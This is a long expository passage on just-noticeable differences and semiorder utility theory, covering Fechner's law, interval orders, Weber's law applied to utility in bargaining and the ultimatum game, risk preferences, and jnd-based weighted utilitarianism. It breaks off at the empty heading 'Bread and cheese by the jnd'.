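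Even the use of differences is a convention. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that preferences that follow the rule u(x) − u(y) > δ also follow the rule w(x)/w(y) > c, where w is the exponential of u and c is the exponential of δ. For example, the plain weights represent the coffee buyer's preferences exactly, with the rule that one weight must be more than 1.1 times the other. A researcher therefore can't tell from her preferences alone whether her threshold is a constant amount of utility or a constant percentage of it, and needs evidence from outside the semiorder about what the utility scale is.

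### Turning a varying jnd into a constant one

The coffee buyer's jnd is 10 g at 100 g and 20 g at 200 g, yet it is 1 unit everywhere on the logarithmic scale. The same conversion works for many other jnd functions. If a person notices an increase from s only when it exceeds jnd(s), we need a scale u on which the increase is always worth one unit:

u(s + jnd(s)) = u(s) + 1.

A solution to this equation starts at some level s₀, with u rising from 0 to 1 in any way over the first jnd. The equation then determines u over each later jnd in turn. For the coffee buyer, the values of u from 100 to 110 g determine those from 110 to 121 g, which determine those from 121 to 133.1 g. The freedom to choose u over the first jnd is the same freedom within a step that Argenziano and Gilboa describe.

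Under Weber's law the equation becomes u((1 + k)s) = u(s) + 1. Its smooth solution, up to a constant, is u(s) = ln s / ln(1 + k), because multiplying s by 1 + k adds ln(1 + k) to ln s.

Weber's law fails at low intensities, where jnd = KS + C often fits better. A small shift of the scale then leads back to a logarithm. Since

s + jnd(s) + C/K = (1 + K)s + C + C/K = (1 + K)(s + C/K),

each jnd multiplies the shifted quantity s + C/K by the same factor, and

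u(s) = ln(s + C/K) / ln(1 + K).

With K = 2% and C = 1 g, the shift is 50 g, and there are about 46 jnds between 10 g and 100 g, compared with 116 under pure Weber's law. Between 10 and 20 kg, both versions give about 35. The corrected scale also has a definite value at zero, so a person who starts from nothing notices an amount only once it exceeds 1 g, whereas pure Weber's law implies that she notices any amount, however small.

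The conversion requires s + jnd(s) to rise continuously with s, so that a larger baseline always takes a larger amount to beat. *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds* (Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet, 2006) surveys the mathematics, including a 1987 theorem by Gensemer. The theorem applies when options vary continuously and a continuous representation with a varying threshold keeps its lower and upper limits in the same order. In that case, a continuous representation with a constant threshold also exists.

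### Luce and Edwards against Fechner

The equation with finite steps is central to a dispute over Fechner's argument. In the standard account, each jnd adds one unit of sensation. Under Weber's law the jnd is kS, so near S the sensation grows by 1/(kS) per gram. Fechner then treated the jnd as infinitely small and integrated, which gives (ln S)/k.

In 1958 Luce and the psychologist Ward Edwards objected that a jnd is a finite step, so Fechner was wrong to treat it as infinitesimal. His formula should add 1 unit for each jnd, but it adds ln(1 + k)/k units, where k is the Weber fraction. For k = 10% that is 0.953. The physicist Elsas had already found this inconsistency in 1886.

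Integrating 1/jnd to build the scale does no harm under Weber's law, or when jnd = Ks + C, because the error changes every step by the same factor and the scale is still a logarithm. For other jnd functions, integration gives a scale of the wrong shape. If the jnd is √s, as it might be for an observer limited by fluctuations in a beam of light, the result is u = 2√s. One jnd then adds 0.83 units at s = 1 and 0.98 units at s = 100, although the scale was meant to make all jnds equal. Luce and Edwards were right that equal jnds require solving the equation for finite steps, u(s + jnd(s)) − u(s) = 1.

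Dzhafarov and Colonius reply that Fechner never made the mistake, because he did not start from jnds. He started from the principle that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio, and he derived the logarithm from it twice. One derivation, which later writers forgot, uses no infinitesimals, since it reduces the problem to an equation that Cauchy had already solved. The better-known derivation uses calculus. Dzhafarov and Colonius blame Fechner for the confusion, because he called both this principle and Weber's finding about jnds "Weber's law".

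In 1887 Fechner replied to Elsas that his own differential equation agrees with Weber's finding only when the Weber fraction is small. Dzhafarov and Colonius add that an experimenter can make the fraction as small as she likes by lowering the criterion for noticing. Under Fechner's formula for the S-shaped curve, a person whose Weber fraction is 10% at the usual 75% criterion has a fraction of about 0.37% at a 51% criterion, and each jnd then adds 0.998 units to the scale.

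This answers the criticism of Fechner, but it doesn't help a theory of utility based on semiorders. The experimenter can shrink the jnd by lowering her criterion, because the jnd is only a point she has picked on a smooth curve. A semiorder has a sharp threshold and no criterion to lower. Semiorder theorists therefore have to count whole jnds, as Luce and Edwards recommended, and accept that the preferences don't fix the values in between. Dzhafarov and Colonius see the same gap in any scale made by counting, since it leaves differences smaller than one jnd without a definite size. They instead add up sensitivity measured from the slope of the S-shaped curve. That requires choice probabilities, which a semiorder leaves out.

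### Margins that no rescaling can equalize

Now suppose the coffee buyer's 100 g bag has an awkward shape that makes its weight hard to judge. She notices that another bag is heavier than this one only if it weighs more than 120 g, but she notices when a bag is more than 5 g heavier than one of 106, 112 or 118 g. She prefers the 118 g bag to the 112 g bag, and the 112 g bag to the 106 g bag, but is indifferent between the 100 g bag and each of these three. This breaks condition 3, so her preferences are not a semiorder and no utility scale with a fixed margin represents them.

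They do form an interval order, in which each option x has its own range of values from ℓ(x) to h(x), and

x ≻ y exactly when ℓ(x) > h(y).

The person prefers x to y when the whole range of x lies above the whole range of y, and is indifferent when the ranges overlap. The awkward bag has the range 100 to 120, and the others have 106 to 111, 112 to 117 and 118 to 123. Fishburn and Mirkin independently proved that preferences on a finite set can be represented by such ranges exactly when they satisfy conditions 1 and 2. If condition 3 also holds, all the ranges can have the same length, and the preferences form a semiorder. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) set out the theorems for both kinds of order side by side in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*.

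A fixed margin can still exist when ranges differ in length. Under Weber's law, the range of a 200 g bag is twice as long as that of a 100 g bag, but both its ends are higher, and taking logarithms makes the two ranges equal in length. The range of the awkward bag, however, contains the whole range from 106 to 111. Stretching or squeezing the scale leaves the shorter range inside the longer one, so the two can't be made equal.

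With few options, interval orders and semiorders differ only slightly. Four options form six pairs, and a person can prefer either member of a pair or be indifferent, which makes 729 possible patterns of answers. Davis-Stober and colleagues count 207 interval orders and 183 semiorders on four options. In each of the 24 extra patterns, the person ranks three options and is indifferent between the fourth and each of them. Only 75 patterns are weak orders, which the standard theory requires. A fixed threshold therefore allows more than twice as many patterns as the standard theory but still rules out about three-quarters of the 729.

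### Infinite sets

On infinite sets, a semiorder may have no fixed-margin representation. For example, suppose a person can choose any amount of a good from 0 to 1 and always prefers more, however small the difference. Her preferences are a weak order and therefore a semiorder. She prefers 1/2 to 0, 3/4 to 1/2, 7/8 to 3/4 and so on, and she prefers 1 to all of these. If the margin is a positive number δ, each step must add more than δ to her utility. The utility of 1 would then have to exceed that of 0 by more than nδ for every whole number n, and no real number is large enough.

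A finite list of amounts never has this problem, because a researcher can space the utilities 2δ apart. In this example, she can also set the margin to zero and use the amount itself as the utility.

A margin of zero doesn't work when indifference isn't transitive. Aleskerov and colleagues give an example from Fishburn, which we can restate in terms of length of life. Someone prefers one life to another if it is more than one day longer, and prefers an endless life to any finite one. She is indifferent between 1 day and 2, and between 2 days and 3, but prefers 3 days to 1, so her margin can't be zero. It can't be positive either, because she prefers 3 days to 1, 5 to 3, 7 to 5 and so on, with utility rising by more than the margin each time, and the endless life would need a utility above every finite number.

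A utility scale with a varying threshold can represent someone who judges that an endless life is better than every finite one and that each extra pair of days is a noticeable improvement. Let the utility range of a life of n days run from 1 − 1/n to 1 − 1/(n + 1), and put the range of the endless life above 1. Each extra day then adds less utility, and the threshold shrinks too. Anyone who insists that every just-noticeable difference has the same positive utility must reject at least one of these judgments. Aleskerov and colleagues prefer varying thresholds on infinite sets partly because such representations exist far more often than those with a constant threshold.

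Beja and Gilboa (1992), in *Numerical representations of imperfectly ordered preferences*, studied sets whose members can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. They showed when a semiorder with intransitive indifference on such a set has a fixed-margin representation. It has one exactly when, for any option we name, every endless chain of noticeable improvements eventually contains something noticeably better than that option, and every endless chain of noticeable losses eventually contains something noticeably worse. The preferences about length of life fail this test, because no finite life is better than an endless one.

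When the options form a continuous range, it matters what happens exactly at the threshold. With finitely many options, it makes no difference whether a person notices increases of more than 1 unit or of at least 1 unit, because a researcher can adjust the utilities slightly to fit either rule. Now suppose that the options are all the real numbers and the person prefers x to y when x − y is at least 1. If we require u(x) > u(y) + δ for this preference, u has to jump upwards at every point. She prefers y + 1 to y, so u(y + 1) must exceed u(y) + δ, but u must not exceed u(y) + δ at any number just below y + 1. This is impossible because an increasing function can jump at only countably many points, and there are uncountably many real numbers. Beja and Gilboa avoid this problem with generalized representations, in which the range of an option may or may not include its endpoints.

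Candeal, Induráin and Zudaire solved the general problem in 2002, although Aleskerov and colleagues find their conditions hard to interpret. Estevan (2020), in *A Debreu's Open Gap Lemma for semiorders*, cites a characterization that is easier to state: a semiorder with intransitive indifference has a fixed-margin representation exactly when it is regular and s-separable. A semiorder is regular if no endless chain of strict preferences is bounded by a single option. It is s-separable, roughly, if a countable set of options is enough to separate all the others.

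Estevan then asks when the utility function can also be continuous, so that a slight change in an option never makes its utility jump. In 1964 the economist Gérard Debreu showed how to remove unnecessary jumps from a utility scale that has no threshold by closing its gaps. Gaps are harder to close with a threshold, because values one jnd apart constrain each other, and closing a gap in one place can open another a full jnd away. The jumps can be measured in jnds, and for some semiorders they can be made smaller than any chosen fraction of a jnd but not removed. Among semiorders with no endless chains of noticeable improvements or losses, Estevan characterizes those that have a continuous representation.

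## Applying Weber's law to changes in utility

Luce's threshold is a fixed margin on a scale that a researcher builds so as to make the margin fixed. A bolder view is that Weber's law governs utility itself. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, apply the law in this way. A person whose utility is u notices a change Δu only if

|Δu| ≥ ku.

If Weber's law holds for utility with k = 10%, someone at a utility of 50 notices a gain of 5, while someone at 500 needs a gain of 50. This could explain why a hot meal stands out in a miserable week and barely registers in a happy one. But the meal may simply add less utility in the happy week, which would explain the difference without a threshold. To tell these explanations apart, we need a utility scale with a non-arbitrary zero, because percentages depend on where zero is set.

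### Utility has no natural zero

Any percentage change in lottery utility depends on where the researcher puts the zero. These scales all represent the same drinker, who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water:

| Scale | Water | Coffee | Tea | Rise from coffee to tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 43% |
| Original × 60, plus 40 | 40 | 82 | 100 | 22% |
| Original plus 10 | 10 | 10.7 | 11 | 2.8% |

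If k is 10%, Weber's law on the original scale implies that she notices the improvement from coffee to tea. If we add 10 to every utility, the same law implies that she doesn't, because the added constant makes the percentage improvement smaller. Changing only the unit wouldn't affect the percentage, so the law would still imply that she notices.

The repair is to measure utility from a reference point d, so that she notices a change only if

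|Δu| ≥ k(u − d).

Adding a constant now shifts u and d by the same amount, and changing the unit multiplies both sides by the same number. With water as the reference point, the rise from coffee to tea is 43% on all three scales.

The difficulty is then choosing d. In bargaining, a natural candidate is the utility that a player gets if the talks fail, which Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan use. Elsewhere the candidates are less convincing. If d is the worst drink on offer, adding a vinegar with a utility of −5 to the menu makes the rise from coffee to tea only 5%, and she stops caring which she gets. If d is her present situation, then u − d is zero at her baseline and she notices every change, however small.

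Weber's law also treats gains and losses differently. With d = 0 and k = 10%, a move from 100 to 110 is just noticeable, but the move back is a drop of only 9.1%, which is too small to notice. To get a preference relation, we have to choose a baseline. If it is always the worse option, she prefers x to y when u(x) − d > (1 + k)(u(y) − d). As with sugar or weight, taking logarithms turns this ratio into a fixed margin, here ln(1 + k) on the scale ln(u − d). Choices between sure options therefore can't distinguish Weber's law for utility from Luce's fixed margin, and anyone who thinks only one of them is true needs a measure of utility that doesn't come from those choices. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* treats jnds as data that standard theory ignores, but they can't supply this measure, because how they vary with utility is what is in question.

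### Thresholds on the lottery scale

Lottery utility provides an independent measure. A researcher can stretch an ordinal scale until the jnd is constant and still represent the same preferences, but if she stretches a lottery scale unevenly, the average utility of the prizes no longer predicts choices between lotteries. On a lottery scale, whether the jnd is constant or grows with utility is therefore a question of fact. Luce studied this case in 1956. He assumed a mixture space, a set in which any two options can be combined in any proportion, as lotteries can, and a linear utility function, which gives a mixture the weighted average of its parts' utilities. He then examined the form of the jnd function. *Linear Utility Functions on Semiordered Mixture Spaces* (Vincke, 1980) gives axioms for preferences of this kind and conditions under which a linear utility function exists.

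In principle the measurement is simple. A ticket with a chance q of tea, and otherwise water, has a utility of q. The experimenter looks for the smallest chance that the drinker prefers to q:

| Chance of tea | Next chance she prefers, fixed margin of 0.05 | Next chance she prefers, Weber's law with k = 10% and d at water |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 22% |
| 70% | 75% | 77% |

The results would even locate the reference point. If the threshold rises with q along a straight line, the line reaches zero at d.

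In practice the method fails because anyone can see that a 71% chance of tea beats a 70% chance. Koida (2021), in *Intransitive indifference with direction-dependent sensitivity*, builds on a similar example from the decision theorist Peter Fishburn. Suppose a person can have 101 for certain, 100 for certain, or a coin toss between 50 and 200. She prefers 101 to 100 without hesitation, yet she may be indifferent between the coin toss and either sure amount. A single threshold on utility can't explain this intransitive indifference, since she notices the smallest difference of the three. Koida therefore lets the threshold depend on the direction of the comparison, meaning how one set of probabilities differs from the other. The threshold can be zero when one lottery is better in every respect. It can also be infinite, and Koida links infinite thresholds to uncertainty about one's own tastes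 and finite ones to imperfect discrimination. If he is right, experimenters won't find a single jnd function of utility, and it makes little sense to ask whether that function obeys Weber's law.

### Why a fixed margin breaks the independence axiom

Even if a single threshold exists, it conflicts with the independence axiom, one of the conditions behind lottery utility. Under this axiom, a person who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds. Since C is equally likely in both, it shouldn't affect the comparison.

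Suppose her margin is δ = 1, and A and B have utilities of 5 and 3. The gap is 2, so she prefers A. Now suppose she chooses between a 40% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, with a 60% chance of C either way. C adds the same utility to both options, so the gap is 0.4 × (5 − 3) = 0.8, which is too small for her to notice. With these utilities, she won't notice the gap whenever the weight on A and B is one half or less, and any preference disappears if the weight is small enough.

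No choice of utilities can avoid this. Koida cites Fishburn's 1968 finding that a semiorder on lotteries that satisfies independence is a weak order, so indifference is transitive. To see why, suppose that x ≻ z and that some option y is indifferent to both. Let m be an even chance of x or z. By independence, mixing both sides of x ≻ z equally with x gives x ≻ m, and mixing them equally with z gives m ≻ z. The semiorder's third condition then requires any other option to be noticeably worse than x or noticeably better than z, so y cannot be indifferent to both.

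The violations are mild, because diluting two options with a third can turn a preference into indifference but never reverses a preference or creates one. Koida makes this pattern an axiom, which he calls irresolute independence. Dalkıran, Dokumacı and Kara (2018), in *Expected Scott-Suppes utility representation*, worked out exactly which preferences over lotteries come from expected utility with a fixed threshold, a problem Fishburn had left open fifty years earlier. Their result also makes sense of the epsilon equilibrium in game theory, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy. If ε is a player's threshold, any gain from changing is too small for her to notice.

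Weber's law also violates independence, but in different cases from a fixed margin, so an experimenter can test between them. Let d = 0 and k = 50%, so that a person prefers A to B because 5 is more than 1.5 times 3. If C is the reference outcome, with a utility of 0, the diluted lotteries are worth 2 and 1.2. She still prefers the lottery with A because the ratio hasn't changed. If C has a utility of 10, the lotteries are worth 8 and 7.2, and she is indifferent. A person with a fixed margin of 1 is indifferent in both cases. So if people keep their preferences when a researcher dilutes both options with the reference outcome, but lose them when the researcher dilutes both with something very good, that is evidence for Weber's law.

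### Bargaining with a percentage threshold

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan apply Weber's law for utility to a bargaining problem. Suppose two players, Ada and Ben, must agree on how to divide 100 units of something, and each player's utility equals the number of units received. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Ada's Weber fraction is k₁ = 10% and Ben's is k₂ = 20%, so Ada is more sensitive to changes in utility.

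The players consider only divisions that leave nothing over. Each of them takes some utility as a baseline, u₁ for Ada and u₂ for Ben, and treats any smaller loss than the jnd as irrelevant. Ada therefore accepts anything from (1 − k₁)u₁ to u₁, and Ben accepts anything from (1 − k₂)u₂ to u₂. The model then requires these two acceptable ranges to contain the same divisions. The best division in Ada's range has to be the worst in Ben's, and the other way round, which gives two equations:

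- Ben's utility when Ada gets u₁ equals (1 − k₂)u₂.
- Ada's utility when Ben gets u₂ equals (1 − k₁)u₁.

With 100 units and linear utility, these become 100 − u₁ = 0.8u₂ and 100 − u₂ = 0.9u₁. The solution is u₁ = 71.4 and u₂ = 35.7. Ada accepts anything from 64.3 to 71.4, which leaves Ben between 28.6 and 35.7, the range he accepts.

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan also describe the equations as the outcome of a negotiation in which each player uses the other's last proposal as a baseline. In one process that leads to the same outcome, each player offers the other the smallest amount that the other would not register as a loss. If Ben starts by asking for 50 out of 100, Ada offers him 80% of that, which is 40, and asks for 60. Ben then offers her 90% of 60, which is 54, and asks for 46, so Ada offers him 36.8 and asks for 63.2. The demands converge to 71.4 for Ada and 35.7 for Ben.

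These demands add up to 107.1, so the players are stuck. The model breaks the deadlock with a further axiom, under which each player provisionally takes what the other has offered and the two then bargain over the remainder by the same rule:

| Round | Units to divide | Ada takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 64.29 | 28.57 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 4.59 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Total after all rounds | | 69.2 | 30.8 |

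When both Weber fractions are small, the acceptable range shrinks almost to a point and the later rounds hardly matter. At that point, moving a little along the line of possible divisions costs Ada a share of her utility proportional to k₁ and gives Ben a share of his proportional to k₂. This is the condition for maximizing

u₁^(k₂/(k₁+k₂)) × u₂^(k₁/(k₁+k₂)).

The result is called the asymmetric Nash solution. John Nash's original solution to the bargaining problem maximizes the unweighted product of the two players' gains, and the asymmetric version gives the players different weights. Here the weights are k₂/(k₁ + k₂) for Ada and k₁/(k₁ + k₂) for Ben, so the more sensitive player gets the larger weight. With linear utility and a 1:2 ratio of Weber fractions, Ada's share tends to two-thirds. At fractions of 1% and 2%, the full procedure already gives her 66.9 units.

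This derivation is attractive because the Weber model does not need Nash's assumption that removing options nobody would choose leaves the agreement unchanged, an assumption many theorists dispute. It also does not require comparing Ada's utility with Ben's, because each threshold is a percentage of the player's own gain.

But the later rounds are hard to reconcile with Weber's law, on which the model is based. After the first round Ada has 64.3 units, so her jnd is about 6.4, and Ben's is about 5.7. They can just notice the 7.1 units that remain, but the half unit left after the second round is far below either threshold, and in the model they still bargain over it in proportion. The outcome also depends on assumptions other than Weber's law. In an earlier version of the paper, from September 2024, each player asks for the most that still leaves room for one more gain that they would notice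 and the other player would not. With linear utility and the same Weber fractions, that rule gives 66.7 and 33.3 immediately, and the demands never conflict. Finally, if Ben asks for 35.7 units and gets 28.6, he knows that he has 7.1 fewer, so the model works only if he sees the loss and still regards it as making no difference to him.

### The ultimatum game

Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan apply the same equations to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both players with nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this should offer the smallest one. In experiments, proposers usually keep more than half but leave the responder a substantial share. In the Weber model, the proposer makes the lowest offer in the responder's acceptable range. Each player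 has the utility ln(1 + x/γ), where x is the amount received and γ is the player's previous wealth.

| Proposer's k | Responder's k | Proposer's wealth | Responder's wealth | Sum | Proposer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 511.7 |
| 1% | 1% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 503.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 619.6 |
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 5 | 100 | 56.9 |
| 10% | 1% | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 151.2 |
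| 1% | 10% | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 894.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 50 | 5 | 1,000 | 621.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 5 | 50 | 1,000 | 396.1 |

Between equals, the proposer keeps slightly more than half, and the advantage shrinks when the players are richer or the sum is smaller. Wealth matters because utility is logarithmic. Near an even split of 1,000, a player who started with 5 has a utility of about 4.6, and 1% of that equals about 23 units of money. A player who started with 500 has a utility of about 0.7, and 1% of that equals only 7 units, so the proposer can take less before the responder objects. Both patterns agree with experiments that Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan cite. They know of no systematic test of the predictions for unequal players, one of which is that a proposer with a coarse threshold keeps only 151 units out of 1,000.

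The agreement is weak evidence for the model, because nobody has measured k for utility and the model can produce almost any split if k is free to vary. The model predicts a proposer's share of 62% only if the Weber fraction is 10%, and at 1% it predicts a nearly even split. The authors note that the fraction probably depends on wealth, which they ignore. They identify the lack of direct experiments on Weber's law for perceived changes in utility as their main open problem. Experiments on money and number provide only indirect evidence.

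Under their logarithmic utility, Weber's law for utility also conflicts with Weber's law for money. With k = 1% and previous wealth of 5, the smallest change a player notices is about 0.7% of her total wealth after a gain of 5, and about 4.6% after a gain of 500. Weber's law for money requires these percentages to be equal. If Weber's law holds for wealth, the law that holds for utility depends on how lottery utility is related to a count of jnds.

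### Counting jnds and choosing between gambles

If Weber's law holds for wealth, a scale that counts jnds is logarithmic. Bernoulli also used a logarithmic scale to value gambles. Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, called this an error, because two people who value sure amounts of wealth in the same way may still treat risks differently.

Sinn asked instead what Weber's law alone implies about risk. He used a broad form of the law, in which people perceive equal relative changes as equal. This goes beyond Weber's findings about thresholds, and it resembles the principle about ratios from which, according to Dzhafarov and Colonius, Fechner derived his logarithm. Sinn applied it to a person with wealth a who faces a random loss C and considers buying full insurance. The most she will pay is the premium P that makes her indifferent:

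U(a − P) = E[U(a − C)],

where U is her lottery utility and E stands for the average over possible losses. Now multiply her wealth and every possible loss by the same number. In relative terms nothing has changed, so she should be willing to pay the same fraction of her wealth, and P must be multiplied by that number too. A theorem of the mathematician Aczél shows that the only increasing functions with this property are ln w and the powers of w, up to a change of zero and unit. Economists call these the functions with constant relative risk aversion, and they measure the aversion with a number ε:

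U(w) = w^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), or ln w when ε = 1.

A person with ε = 0 cares only about average wealth, and higher values mean more caution. Weber's law determines the family of utility functions but not ε. The next table shows how much the choice of ε matters for a person with 100,000 who has an even chance of losing half of it. The last column assumes that she notices changes in wealth of 2% or more.

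| ε | Lottery utility | Most she pays for insurance | Her jnd in lottery utility at a wealth of 1,000,000, compared with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2√w | 27,145 | 10 times as large |
| 1 | ln w | 29,289 | the same |
| 2 | −1/w | 33,333 | a hundredth as large |

So Weber's law can hold for wealth without holding for utility. If it holds for wealth, it also holds for utility when ε is less than 1 and the reference point is zero wealth. With ε = 0.5, for instance, a 2% rise in wealth always raises lottery utility by about 1%. At ε = 1, the jnd in utility is a fixed margin, as in the simplest semiorder. Above 1, it shrinks as the person gets richer, which is the opposite of Weber's law.

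To separate feelings about wealth from attitudes to risk, Sinn borrowed a two-step scheme from the economist Krelle. Wealth first produces a felt utility, ln w, and a second function then turns felt utility into lottery utility. The second function is a straight line if ε = 1 and an exponential otherwise, with a degree of risk aversion of ε − 1. Suppose a person is offered an even chance of gaining or losing 10 jnds of wealth, at 2% each. If ε = 1, she is indifferent to the gamble. If ε = 2, she would give up almost one jnd of wealth to avoid it, and if ε = 0.5, it is worth about half a jnd to her. The number of jnds between any two levels of wealth is the same in all three cases, but lottery utility is the same as a count of jnds only if ε = 1.

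Sinn admitted that Fechner had never justified the assumption that all jnds feel equally large. Sinn's own case for the logarithm rests on experiments in which people judged intervals directly. In 1872 Joseph Plateau had painters mix a grey halfway between black and white, and their greys gave a curve somewhat flatter than a logarithm. Delboeuf soon repeated the test with rotating disks, which allowed more exact measurements, and found a logarithmic curve. This is respectable evidence about shades of grey, but to apply it to wealth Sinn had to assume that people perceive wealth as they perceive lightness or length.

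He also extended the theory to a person planning consumption over many periods. If the felt utility of each period's consumption is logarithmic, relative risk aversion moves towards 1 as the person ages. With ten equally important periods and an initial ε of 3, it falls to 2 by the sixth period and to 1.2 by the last. An old person has little lifetime utility left at stake, so her attitude to risks in felt utility hardly matters, and a count of jnds would come close to her lottery utility.

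### Evolution and the logarithm

Eighteen years later Sinn partly changed his mind. Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that natural selection favours ε = 1. He imagines populations whose members inherit different attitudes to risk. In each generation a population grows by a factor that depends on its choices and on luck that affects all its members alike, such as a drought. These growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. By the law of large numbers, the population with the highest average logarithm almost certainly becomes the largest over many generations.

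For example, suppose that cautious parents always choose a growth factor of 1.3, while bold parents choose a gamble that gives 3 or 0.5 with equal chances. The gamble has the higher average, 1.75. But one good and one bad generation together multiply the bold population by 1.5, and the cautious one by 1.69. After 100 generations with equal numbers of good and bad draws, the bold population is less than 0.3% as large as the cautious one. The bold population's expected size is still trillions of times larger, because a few extremely lucky histories that almost never happen dominate the average.

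Sinn proved that a population that maximizes the expected logarithm of its growth factor will, with probability approaching one, come to outnumber any population that makes consistently worse choices by this standard. The printed proof assumes a bound on the variance of the difference between two growth factors, but it needs a bound on the variance of the difference between their logarithms, and is valid with that assumption.

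Sinn linked offspring to wealth by assuming that the number of surviving children is proportional to the parents' resources. He accepted that this fails for the very rich, because fertility limits how many children they can have, and he expected them to be more averse to risk than logarithmic utility implies. With these qualifications, he concluded that "Bernoulli may have been right after all". He could not say whether sensation and risk preferences are logarithmic for separate reasons or a common one.

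The proof gives no reason to think that they are connected, since it doesn't involve thresholds or perception. It also applies only to risks that affect a whole population together. When risks are independent across individuals, good and bad luck average out within each generation, and Sinn expects natural selection to produce people who are nearly neutral about them. Many modern risks, such as a house fire or a failed business, are mostly independent. A person who is neutral about such a risk has a lottery utility proportional to her wealth, not to a count of jnds.

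## Using just-noticeable differences to compare utility between people and goods

A count of jnds may be a poor guide to how people gamble, but its unit could be the same for everyone, unlike that of lottery utility. A planner who knows all of two people's choices between gambles still can't tell whether one's gain exceeds the other's loss. Several economists have argued that jnds make this comparison possible, and that they also explain how one person weighs different goods against each other.

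### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

Edgeworth wrote in "The Hedonical Calculus" (1879), which he reprinted in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". He wanted to turn utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, into a calculation. He measured happiness by its intensity, its duration and the number of people who enjoy it, and counted intensity in just-perceivable steps above a neutral zero. On this measure, three people who each spend an hour two steps above zero enjoy as much in total as one person who spends an hour six steps above it.

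Edgeworth called the equality of just-perceivable increments of pleasure "a first principle incapable of proof", but he also argued for it. If a person prefers one such increment to another, he reasoned, it must be because the first is more pleasant. But then the first consists of at least two just-perceivable increments, so it was not just perceivable. The argument works only when both increments start from the same level. Under Weber's law, the jnd for a 10 kg weight is a hundred times the jnd for a 100 g weight, yet nobody can divide it into two changes that are noticeable at 10 kg. Pleasures could behave the same way. Edgeworth saw the parallel with temperature and weight, and answered, "not without hesitation", that with pleasure only the feeling itself counts.

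Edgeworth compared people by extending the principle to every being that can feel. The economist William Stanley Jevons had accepted that a person can weigh her own pleasures against each other but denied that anyone can compare hers with someone else's. Edgeworth replied that both comparisons face the same kinds of difficulty. An observer has to infer other people's feelings, which makes each measurement less certain, but she can average over many more measurements. He also conceded that the equation holds exactly only "in the limit of perfect evolution", because real people give a future pleasure less weight than a present one.

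### A theorem about what society notices

Argenziano and Gilboa gave Edgeworth's proposal a mathematical basis in their paper on weighted utilitarianism, which the *Economic Journal* published in 2019. In their model, each person i has a semiorder over her own bundles of goods, with a threshold representation (uᵢ, δᵢ). Society also has a semiorder, over allocations, which specify everyone's bundle at once. Its representation is (u₀, δ₀). All the utility functions are continuous, and nobody has a best or a worst bundle. One axiom, Consistency, connects society to its members:

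*If two allocations differ only in what person i gets, society prefers one to the other exactly when person i does.*

The theorem concerns jnd-grids. These are sets of allocations in which any two differ, for each person, by a whole number of that person's jnds. Consistency holds exactly when social utility is a continuous, increasing function of the individual utilities and, on every jnd-grid,

u₀(x) = c + Σ (δ₀/δᵢ) uᵢ(xᵢ),

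where c is a constant for that grid. Society adds up individual utilities and gives each person a weight inversely proportional to her jnd. In other words, it counts jnds and treats everyone's alike.

The proof rests on what happens when person i's utility rises by exactly δᵢ and everyone else's bundle stays the same. She doesn't notice, because she notices only increases greater than δᵢ. By Consistency, society doesn't notice either, so social utility has risen by at most δ₀. But if her utility rises by even slightly more than δᵢ, both she and society notice, so social utility has risen by more than δ₀. Since the functions are continuous, a rise of exactly δᵢ must add exactly δ₀. This holds whatever the other people have, so a planner can move between any two points of a grid one person and one jnd at a time, adding or subtracting δ₀ at each step. If one person gains three jnds and another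 loses two, social utility rises by δ₀.

Between grid points, the theorem guarantees only that social utility is continuous and increasing. To fill the gaps, Argenziano and Gilboa suggest applying Consistency at every criterion for noticing a difference, from 75% of trials down towards 50%. The grid becomes finer as the criterion falls. The approach needs extra axioms to connect the criteria.

*Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* uses a parking space as its main example. Jim uses a wheelchair, Bob can walk, and only one of them can have the reserved space beside their office. Suppose the alternative is 800 m away, and Jim notices each additional 100 m while Bob notices each additional 400 m. Parking there would make Jim worse off by eight jnds and Bob by two, so society should give Jim the reserved space. The paper presents this count as a model of the ordinary moral thought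 that walking the distance is "no big deal" for Bob. The same reasoning supports progressive taxation. If two taxpayers both have a Weber fraction of 2% for income, a tax of 1,000 lowers the utility of the one with 100,000 by about half a jnd and the utility of the one with 10,000 by about five.

The same working paper uses the jnd count to describe how markets weight people's utilities. Two people with identical jnds and logarithmic utility have 90 and 10 units of money. An equal split would maximize the unweighted sum of their utilities. The existing split maximizes a weighted sum only if the richer person's jnds count nine times as much as the poorer person's. Argenziano and Gilboa call the market's weights "one dollar one vote", in contrast to Edgeworth's "one person one vote". They criticize markets for taking the inequality as given, not for creating it.

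The step-counting argument is older than its use in ethics. In *Aggregation of Semiorders*, Gilboa and Lapson (1995) studied how a semiorder on combinations of things relates to semiorders on the separate things. A 1990 draft applied one main result to both social choice and decisions under uncertainty, but only the second application was published. Under uncertainty, possible states of the world take the place of people, and expected utility, like social utility, is a weighted sum. Gilboa and Lapson found that expected utility of the kind Savage derived needs significantly weaker axioms when preferences are semiorders than when they are weak orders. In both cases, the explanation is that a weak order has no smallest noticeable step, so a theorist who wants a sum has to build additivity into the axioms some other way.

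### Bread and cheese by the jnd

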